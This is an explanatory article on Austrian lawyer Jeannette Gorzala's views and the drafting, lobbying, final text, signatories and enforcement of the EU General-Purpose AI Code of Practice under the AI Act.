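# Jeannette Gorzala on the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

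## Gorzala's roles and the law behind the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. A company can follow the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They wrote three drafts under heavy lobbying before the final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

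Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian lawyer who spoke for European AI companies while the EU negotiated the AI Act and has advised the Austrian government on AI. Her recorded views from the negotiations concern the Act, because the Code did not exist yet. They are still relevant to the Code because she discussed what model makers should have to disclose and whether voluntary rules work.

### Career and affiliations

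Gorzala studied international business and law and has more than 15 years' experience in commercial law firms and investment banking, according to the City of Vienna's *AI Expert*innenpool* (2024), a brochure on ten experts who advise the city. She founded the law firm go_legal, which works on business law and new technologies, and Act.AI.Now, which trains organisations in the use and internal governance of AI. She spoke in the Austrian parliament on 16 April 2024 as a partner of go_legal and founder of Act.AI.Now.

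Her main political role was at the European AI Forum, an umbrella body of national AI associations. She was its vice-president by February 2024, when she spoke at an AI festival in Cannes. Her speaker page there, WAICF's *Jeannette GORZALA*, describes her as representing more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs. The Vienna brochure refers instead to 2,000 companies and credits her with giving them a consolidated voice while the Act was being developed. "Entrepreneurs" is probably the better description, since the Forum has since counted over 3,000 members in 13 national associations, including organisations and individual experts. The figure indicates the network's reach and does not mean that 2,000 firms had each approved her positions.

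Austria presented its first AI Advisory Board on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). By September 2024, Gorzala was both deputy chair of the board and chief policy officer of AI Austria, a think tank.

These roles gave her interests that do not fully coincide, though none made her a spokeswoman for the big model makers. The European AI Forum's members want light, clear rules. In its October 2025 consultation statement, *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)*, the Forum complained that overlapping transparency duties and duplicate documentation raise costs and slow innovation. That is the Forum's position, not a statement by Gorzala. But small AI firms often build on models trained by others, so they benefit when suppliers have to document their models. Gorzala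 also had a professional stake in the law going ahead, since she regularly advises clients who are preparing for it, according to UNLEASH's conference profile, *Jeannette Gorzala*.

### Did she help to draft the Code?

SwissCognitive's undated profile, *Jeannette Gorzala*, describes her as "a member of the EU AI Office Working Groups". The AI Office is the Commission department that organised the drafting of the Code and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It ran four working groups for the Code, and membership in one would connect her to the drafting much more closely than the rest of her public record does. However, the profile does not name a group, a year or a capacity.

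The AI Office has also run other working groups. In November 2025 it began a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, with two groups of experts, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. Gorzala had spoken at some length about labelling deepfakes in 2024, so the profile could just as well refer to these groups. The Vienna brochure lists no AI Office role for her, but it dates from September 2024, when work on the general-purpose Code was only starting, so the omission is weak evidence that she had none.

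Gorzala was not one of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the drafts. That group included the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, whom the Commission introduced in a notice that Sharing4Good reposted as *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If Gorzala took part, it was as one of about a thousand stakeholders, who could join working group meetings and answer surveys on each draft under the European Commission's process. The evidence does not establish that she did.

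### Her views on the AI Act before the drafting

EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023. Gorzala made her fullest comments on general-purpose models shortly afterwards in *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the website of Schrack Seconet, a Viennese maker of fire-alarm and communication systems. She called the EU a trailblazer and said the crucial matter now was implementation: what the guidelines for high-risk uses and generative models would look like, and how the future authority would enforce them.

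She liked that the deal exempted research and gave start-ups and smaller firms "sandboxes", supervised spaces in which they can experiment with AI. It also created one internal market with equal rules, which she expected to be a significant relief for developers and for businesses that use AI. She welcomed the duties to document large language models and pass on information about them. She thought nobody yet knew enough about these models to judge their risks, partly because the science was young and partly because the providers were not very transparent. Documentation would come first, and could lead to better-targeted risk rules.

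Her criticism concerned the line between ordinary models and those with "systemic risk", which carry extra duties. The Act sets that line at 10^25 operations of training computation. Gorzala thought this threshold was "easy to circumvent" but did not explain how, and she added that further implementing measures would come. The worry is reasonable because the threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation.

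On 16 April 2024 she spoke at a forum on AI in business. The Austrian Parliament's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024) gives the full transcript. Her talk was about media and democracy, mostly deepfakes and the Act's labelling rules. She said that each of those rules had an exception, that this confused consumers and media companies, and that clarity was urgently needed.

In the discussion afterwards, she described the market for large models as a de facto oligopoly of three or four suppliers, naming OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic, and said she wanted more variety and more specialised models. She said Europe should build technology and not only regulate it, but that it lacked computing power, chips and electricity, and its existing computing resources were too scattered for training large models. In the Schrack Seconet interview she had also advised against trying to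 copy ChatGPT. She saw better chances in smaller models for particular industries, in open source, and in models that combine text and images.

Isabell Claus, who runs the Viennese company thinkers.ai, objected at the forum that regulation scares off entrepreneurs because they cannot know how the law will classify their product's risk, now or later. Gorzala answered that the Act was not yet in force and so could not be holding innovation back. She blamed a weak innovation culture, the departure of researchers and a lack of investment. Her answer is hard to dispute as an account of Europe's past, but it does not fully address Claus's concern about the future, because founders deciding today what to build will consider the rules that are coming.

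Gorzala, who represents small AI companies, was worried about uncertainty. When someone in the audience asked about small firms without legal expertise, she praised the advice desk at RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and said it would be decisive to get to work and give guidance quickly. In these two sources, she did not say that she feared the burden of the Act. The warnings about start-ups came from Claus and from Tristan Post, a lecturer at the Technical University of Munich, who pointed to makers of medical devices that no longer launch products in Europe because compliance costs too much.

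She also thought a binding law was necessary because not everyone follows voluntary recommendations. The EU had had ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI since 2018, she said, and people had still suffered serious harm from AI systems. Her argument doesn't quite apply to the Code, which is also voluntary, because the Code rests on legal duties that bind a company whether or not it signs, while the ethics guidelines had no law behind them.

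### What the Act requires of model providers

Article 53 of the Act, in the text of 2024, applies to every provider: any company or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A provider must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
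2. give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders who do not want others to mine their works;
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

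Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The duty to inform other companies matters most to the kind of firm that Gorzala's Forum represents. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, has illustrated the supply chain with OpenAI, Oracle, SAP and the City of Hamburg (Zenner, in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*). A start-up with ten employees could take SAP's place, license a model from a large provider and use it to build software that the city buys to assess who is eligible for a public benefit. The Act counts this use as high-risk, so the start-up would have to write technical documentation for its own product, test its accuracy, manage its risks and give the city proper instructions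 for use.

It cannot do this properly without information that only the supplier has. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum that the supplier must provide: the tasks the model is meant for and the uses the supplier forbids, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The supplier may still protect its trade secrets, so the two sides can disagree about how much detail is enough. A start-up of ten people is badly placed to argue this with one of four suppliers. It has the right to complain to the AI Office if it believes that the supplier is breaking the rules, but a common format that all suppliers accept would probably help it more. Documentation for downstream companies was part of the task of the Code's first working group, as the Center for Data Innovation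 (2024) noted in its submission to the drafters.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

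The 10^25 figure that Gorzala criticised only creates a presumption. A provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to warrant the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, based, for example, on its capabilities or number of business users, and it can change the threshold itself. So a company cannot be sure of avoiding the duties by training just under the threshold. Whether these powers answer her objection depends on how willing the Commission is to use them.

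### How a code comes about, and what signing does

Articles 53 and 55 are brief, and terms such as "sufficiently detailed" and "state of the art" are too general for an engineer to act on. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice with concrete measures covering at least the duties in those two articles. The AI Office starts the process and may invite model providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting. Civil society, academics, industry and downstream companies may support it. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes to be ready.

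The AI Office and the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, then assess whether the code is adequate. They found this Code adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 56, the Commission may go further and approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure that gives it general validity across the EU. If the Code had failed or turned out inadequate by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts could not count on avoiding such rules.

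A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not bring a formal presumption of conformity. *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* explains that the Act gives this presumption only to companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write, and that the Code is an interim measure until such standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warned its clients that the Code is "not a 'safe harbour'" because a signatory still has to carry out what it has promised. The Commission offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal clarity, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. The Act also obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it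 sets a fine.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the Code, and warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) sets out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The supplier's signature does not change what the start-up in the example is legally entitled to, but it does give the start-up a public text to cite when the documentation it receives is too thin.

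## The three drafts and the lobbying over them, 2024 to April 2025

Gorzala has no known published comment on any of the three drafts. The closest is her remark about implementation in the Schrack Seconet interview, before the drafting began. Nothing shows which draft she preferred or whether she thought the big companies' complaints were fair. The drafts did address how much the maker of a large model must disclose and to whom, which she had spoken about.

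### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. It divided the work among four groups, listed in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The first handled transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with models with systemic risk. One covered how to identify and assess the risks, another how to reduce them by technical means, and the third how a company should govern itself. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

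The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, so the working groups involved less joint work than their name suggests. Everyone else had only two weeks to send written comments on the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. At the end of the process, the European AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. That is roughly 530 responses per draft, so a large share of the participants probably didn't respond in any given round.

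Model providers attended the general meetings like everyone else, but the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's page on the procedure, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives as the reason that providers are the Code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the fourth round was scheduled for the last week of March 2025. The Commission did not announce until the third draft that the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies, meaning those that build products on another company's model.

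### From an outline to a detailed text

The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, had 36 pages and 22 measures. The chairs said it was "light in detail" because they had not had time for more. They planned to divide each measure into sub-measures, each with performance indicators to show whether a company was complying. Some rules would require a company to have certain protections in place if tests showed that its model had a certain dangerous capability. The chairs also promised simpler ways for small companies to comply. They included open questions throughout the draft and warned that they might still add, remove or change measures.

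A fuller second draft followed five weeks later, on 19 December. The European Commission expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but the chairs did not finish it until 11 March. In it, they dropped the performance indicators and arranged the text as 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk.

The third draft also brought a standard form for documenting a model, which marked which items a provider had to give to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. This helped small firms that license a model, because they no longer had to work out what to ask for, though they still had to ask. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that sat in three of the working groups, objected in its comments on the draft that providers would have to publish only their "contact details". Journalists and researchers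 could therefore see very little, while downstream companies could see what they had requested.

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, expected most downstream companies in the EU to be start-ups, small businesses and public bodies. The institute pointed out in its position paper on the Code that their suppliers are mostly foreign.

### The list of systemic risks

The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk:

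- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

CAIDP wanted the chairs to go further and add "fundamental rights violations at scale". In the third draft, the chairs instead moved large-scale illegal discrimination, which was still on the main list in the second, to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider. That left four kinds of risk that every provider of such a model had to assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry.

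The change matters because a company must analyse every risk on the main list for each model covered. For a risk on the secondary list, the company first judges whether the risk is relevant, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it is not.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports each side. It describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which fits discrimination poorly because small, old models can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that narrowing the law in this way through a code of practice was dangerous and undemocratic. The shorter list is a defensible reading of the definition, but it is not what these negotiators believed they had agreed to.

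### Assessment by outside evaluators

A company has reasons not to test its own model thoroughly, so the first draft included a measure for independent experts to test a model before its release and continue to examine it afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, lobbied for the same thing. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), states that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

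Large companies disliked the idea of outside testing. It was one of the objections raised by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who told Politico early in 2025 that the Code was a step in the wrong direction.

The chairs kept the requirement for independent assessment in the third draft anyway. A provider had to obtain an assessment before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, unless an exception applied, for example if it could not find a qualified assessor. That exception is reasonable because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make weapons, but a company could abuse it by not searching very hard.

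### Copyright

In the first draft, providers had to follow robots.txt, the file that lists what automated programs may not collect from a website. They had to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites and make checks before contracting for someone else's dataset. They also had to publish information on how they respected rightsholders' opt-outs.

The March 2025 draft kept most of these subjects but softened the wording. Providers would only have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever collected an outside dataset had followed robots.txt, and reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites. The draft encouraged providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy but no longer required it. Rightsholders could still expect information about the crawlers.

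"Reasonable efforts" is a normal phrase in contracts and can create a real duty, but it is weak here because a photographer or publisher outside the company cannot see what efforts the company made. At the end of March, a coalition of authors', performers' and other rightsholders' organisations declared that having no code would be better than having this one. That was partly a negotiating position, but it also made some sense, because a signatory could later point to a weak official text as proof of good behaviour.

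### Did the drafts go beyond the law?

Companies complained throughout that the chairs were adding duties the EU's legislators had never passed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on the second draft, published in the German parliament's register, predicted "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" rules. A German-language paper in the same register, *AI Act Code of Practice*, claimed the drafts would counteract the Act and upset its balance between supporting innovation and requiring compliance.

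These are lobbying papers, and the first describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", which is odd because the chairs came largely from universities and research. But lawyers who were not obviously campaigning saw the same problem. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (December 2024) that the first draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act". The legal essay *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 8 April 2025) argued that the forthcoming Code threatened to undermine the Act.

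The strength of the complaint depends on the measure, and it is quite strong on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify that an outsider must do it, and the Act's recitals allow either internal or independent external testing. The chairs could answer that Article 55 also requires evaluation according to the state of the art. If the best available practice includes outside testing, a code meant to spell out that practice may call for it.

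The complaint is weaker on copyright, because the Act requires a policy for complying with all EU copyright law, not just the opt-outs. A policy that let a company collect books from piracy sites would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The companies had a stronger case against checks on purchased datasets, which are further from the Act's wording.

On systemic risks, the other side accused the chairs of departing from the Act. CAIDP warned that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", citing transparency and fundamental rights among its concerns. By March, critics had accused the chairs both of exceeding the law and of falling short of it. The two accusations mostly concerned different passages and both could be true, so together they do not prove that the chairs had found the right balance.

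The Act's vagueness made the dispute hard to settle. In *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025), Kutterer and Karathanasis argued that ambiguities in the text give the AI Office substantial discretion, so policy choices can pass as interpretation. If they are right, companies that called something "beyond the law" were often objecting that it went beyond their preferred reading of the Act.

Smaller companies had a different complaint. ACT, a lobby group for small technology businesses, acknowledged that the draft promised proportionate treatment but said it included no templates or simplified requirements to provide it. In practice, ACT said, smaller firms would have to meet the same standards as major developers. Allied for Startups and 12 other industry organisations issued an undated *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*. They called the version they reviewed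 a step in the right direction but still too complex and burdensome.

Start-ups did not all want the same thing, however. A start-up that trains its own general-purpose model saves money when the Code requires less, but one that licenses a model loses information it may need to meet its own legal duties. The appliedAI Institute's paper was about firms that license models. Gorzala had welcomed documentation duties in the Act, which is closer to those firms' interest, but inferring her opinion of the drafts from that would be a guess.

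### The lobbying investigation

On 30 April 2025 two organisations that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, published an investigation of the drafting. They drew on interviews and lobbying papers, including one from Meta against the second draft, and concluded that large technology companies had a structural advantage and had used it to weaken the Code.

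They based the first part of this on the provider workshops. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI could talk to the chairs in a small setting, while most other participants attended very large online meetings, where they submitted questions through a polling tool and voted on each other's. The Commission's timetable confirms that the separate workshops took place and began before the first draft. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the companies that train these models know in detail what a given test costs or whether it can be done. But providers also have reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and nobody with an opposing interest was there to object.

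Other groups had some access. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had contributed since September 2024. Its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) began by welcoming the openness BEUC had found.

The second part, that lobbying weakened the text, is harder to establish. The companies pressed hard between the second and third drafts. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code as it stood and called its requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. Google's Walker had objected to both the copyright measures and outside testing. The third draft softened the copyright measures but kept outside testing. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, still complained about both after the third draft.

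The copyright changes fit the investigators' claim best, because companies asked for weaker requirements and the next draft weakened them. Even so, this sequence does not show that lobbying caused the changes. The chairs had announced from the start that they would revise everything. They also had to produce rules that providers would sign voluntarily, which gave the companies influence with or without workshop meetings. The political mood had changed too. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at the Paris AI summit in February, and the Commission had begun to talk mainly about simplification and competitiveness.

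The evidence that lobbying changed the risk list is even weaker. The chairs moved discrimination off the main list after the companies' campaign, but Walker's and Kaplan's best-known complaints were about other things. The definition in the Act also gave the chairs a legal reason to make the change unprompted. Showing that lobbying caused it would require matching a company's request to the deleted passage and knowing why the chairs agreed.

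The US government's intervention came too late to explain any of these changes. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and the letter became public in late April 2025, more than six weeks after the third draft. By then the chairs were working on the final version, so the letter could only affect what they or the Commission did next.

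## The late final text and the companies that signed, May 2025 to December 2026

After the Code missed its deadline, Gorzala kept working publicly on other parts of the AI Act. She was scheduled to give a short opening talk on what the Act means for applied research at a workshop in Vienna on 21 October 2025. The agenda, *Wettbewerbsvorteil Regulierung* (2025), from Austria's research funding agency FFG, lists her as a member of the government's AI advisory board and gives only the topic of her talk. On 2 July 2026 she presented a webinar on labelling AI content, and RTR, the regulator whose advice desk she had praised in 2024, published her slides. Neither event is evidence of what she thinks of the final Code, the companies that signed it or its enforcement.

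The slides do bear on how companies in a supply chain share responsibility. In *KI-Transparenz*, Gorzala (2026) drew a chain from the model provider to the system provider, then to the company that uses the system, and finally to the audience. She advised organisations to put someone in charge of labelling, write down their rules, keep evidence of their decisions, set up a way to correct mistakes, and bind their partners by contract to the same standard. One of her examples was Air Canada, which was liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares.

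Her advice on contracts suits a company that hires an advertising agency or a software developer. It would help much less with the supplier of a large model, because a small start-up can hardly dictate terms to such a supplier and has to rely on the supplier's legal duty to document its model.

### Why the Code was late

The consultation on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. That left the chairs about a month to read the comments and finish the text before the 2 May deadline.

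Deloitte attributes the delay to "substantive disagreements between stakeholders". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies still saw serious problems in the third draft. Rightsholders and several members of the European Parliament wanted changes in the opposite direction. The chairs could not reconcile these groups in a few more weeks, but they needed a text that the AI Office would find adequate and that large providers would sign.

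Missing the May deadline had no direct legal consequence, because the Commission could set its own rules only if no adequate Code existed by 2 August.

Meanwhile, companies and some governments were asking the EU to slow down the whole Act. In May a group of industry associations published *Putting Simplification into Action* (EuroISPA, 2025), which linked the unfinished Code to the Commission's promise of simpler regulation. Poland, which then chaired the meetings of EU ministers, used the one in Luxembourg on 6 June to promote a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would have paused or postponed parts of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, did not rule out a delay (Agence Europe, *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*).

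On 25 June CCIA, the trade association that had criticised the third draft, asked the EU's heads of state and government to obtain a pause from the Commission. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025), CCIA argued that central requirements were not ready in time. Early in July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period.

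The companies had a point about the timing. Andrews noted in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that some countries had not yet chosen a lead authority to enforce the Act, and that guidance on general-purpose AI was late. The Commission published the Code 23 days before the duties began, and its guidelines on who counts as a provider came eight days after the Code. Some of the large companies had contributed to the delay by contesting the drafts, but the small firms that also had to prepare were hardly to blame.

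Companies also had some leeway despite the refusal of a pause, because fines for model providers would start only later, as the law firm Noerr pointed out on 1 August 2025. A company that needed more time to comply was breaking the law but did not yet risk a penalty from the AI Office.

### The final text

Different groups of chairs wrote the final Code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The chairs reduced the third draft's 18 commitments to 12, ten of them on safety and security, partly by merging some, so the lower number does not mean that a third of the duties disappeared.

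#### Transparency

A signatory fills in a Model Documentation Form for each model and keeps it up to date. The form covers the model's architecture, size, uses, training data, computation and energy consumption. It also marks which entries are for downstream companies and which are only for authorities. If a downstream company needs more information to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the signatory normally has to supply it within 14 days.

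That deadline helps small firms, which could otherwise wait months for an answer with a product ready to sell. A prompt reply can still contain too little detail.

The public gained little, since signatories must publish contact details for requests but the chairs only encouraged them to consider publishing the documentation itself. CAIDP had criticized the third draft for the same reason.

#### Copyright

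The final copyright chapter is looser than the third draft on datasets that a provider gets from someone else. The chairs deleted the measure that required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector had followed robots.txt. A provider can therefore obtain data from others that its own crawler would not have been allowed to collect, though it must still obey copyright law.

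The chairs removed the phrase "reasonable efforts" from the rule on piracy sites. Signatories must now exclude these sites from their crawling, and can no longer excuse a failure by saying that they tried. The rule is also narrower, because it covers only sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. A new piracy site falls outside it until it has been recognised as one.

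Signatories must also follow robots.txt when they crawl the web themselves, take technical precautions against output that unlawfully copies protected works, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. At the end of July 2025, a coalition of rightsholders' organisations rejected the result as a missed opportunity.

#### Systemic risks

The main list still has the third draft's four kinds of risk, and large-scale discrimination did not return to it.

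The provider must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. This is a little stricter than a list of extra risks to consider, because the provider has to carry out the search and explain the result to the AI Office. The provider still decides whether discrimination by its model amounts to a systemic risk, so the members of Parliament who had protested in March got only a small part of what they wanted.

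A signatory sets in advance the level of each risk it would accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and releases it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release. It also reports serious incidents by set deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

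#### Outside evaluators

The chairs kept the requirement for independent external evaluation at about the same strength as in the third draft. A signatory can skip it if its model is similarly safe to or safer than another model that has already gone through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The chairs gave a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it looked and found nobody.

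The first exception may matter more in practice, because companies release updated models every few months and will be tempted to describe an update as similar to the last one. The Code sets conditions for that comparison, but the company makes it and the AI Office can only check it afterwards.

Large companies got only some of what they wanted. They had objected to outside testing since early 2025, but the final text kept it. They did better on copyright, where the final text dropped one of the disputed measures.

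Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, said on the day of publication that the text was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law. It still complained of too much bureaucracy and of very extensive but vaguely worded duties to check for risks. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, called the Code "Delayed, Yet Full of Promise", a friendlier verdict than the one published on the same website in April.

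### Approval and signatures

The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in the week before the duties took effect, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. In its opinion of 1 August 2025, quoted by the compliance company Dastra, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55.

There is no deadline for signing, but the European Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. By the end of July 26 companies had done so, according to the business blog Xpert.Digital. The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026:

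| Base | Signatories of the whole Code |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| France | LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb |
| Other countries, or small firms with little public profile | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, Dweve, Open Hippo |

At least five of the companies on the 2025 list are no longer on it, including small firms such as Lawise and Accexible. These small firms may have found that they were not providers of general-purpose models under the Act, in which case they would have had no use for the Code. All the large providers that signed in 2025 are still on the list.

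Anthropic was a willing signatory. It announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it said it had long supported. The safety chapter also suited it commercially. Anthropic already had a published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

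Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, who had called the draft Code a step in the wrong direction, wrote on 30 July that the company hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. He remained concerned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back the development of models in Europe. These reservations do not limit Google's commitments, but they indicate where it is likely to disagree with the AI Office about interpretation.

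Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission allows this, but xAI has to prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, who had threatened this in February, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act, and would hurt European companies that want to build businesses on the most advanced models.

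Kaplan's legal objection is somewhat persuasive on outside evaluators but less so on documentation, where the Code mostly organises information that the Act already requires. His concern for European companies is also only partly convincing. They would lose out if Meta withheld a model from Europe, but the documentation duties exist largely for their benefit.

No well-known Chinese provider, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, is on the list. Like Meta, these companies have the same duties as signatories if they place models on the EU market. However, the AI Office may find it harder to get documents from a company with few staff or assets in Europe. A European start-up that builds on one of these models also has no promise from the provider to answer within 14 days.

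### Enforcement since August 2025

As the duties took effect, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2025), told companies and public bodies that they could now demand the information they needed from their model suppliers. The AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would help them comply.

In January 2026 the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. It could settle practical questions the Code leaves open, such as how similar two models must be before the second can skip an outside evaluation. It also gives signatories regular access to the authority that supervises them, much as the provider workshops did during the drafting. Companies that only license models are not members unless they have signed the Code.

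The EU reopened the Act during the same period. In October 2025 the European AI Forum, where Gorzala had been vice-president, asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months to the rules on high-risk systems. It argued that the necessary technical standards would come too late and that small companies would need about a year to apply them. The statement does not mention the Code or Gorzala, so it does not show what she thought. In her slides of July 2026, Gorzala told organisations that compliance comes about in the work they already do with AI, not on 2 August 2026. She was talking about the rules on labelling, not those on high-risk systems, so her advice does not conflict with the Forum's request.

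The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to LexisNexis webinar slides (2026). The proposal was mainly about more time for high-risk systems and would not have suspended model providers' duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The European Commission can impose fines. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Meta did not sign the Code, so the AI Office first has to judge whether Meta's own methods are good enough, which is more work for both.

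Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This matters more for start-ups whose products still run on one of these older models than for the leading providers' newest models, which all came out later. These start-ups may have to wait another year before the AI Office can force their suppliers to document the models.

Criticism of the enforcement began early. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Commission faced complaints at home about the pace and resourcing of its work on the Act, and that an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had attacked it. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, had lobbied for stricter rules on testing. The concern about staff is still plausible, since the AI Office needs people who can judge whether a company tested a frontier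 model well.

Two months was a short time to judge the pace. An investigation would normally begin with a request for documents. Noerr describes the Act's confidentiality rules as applying to everyone involved in carrying out the Act, and these rules can keep much of that stage out of public view. The number of announced cases is therefore a poor measure of how active the AI Office has been.

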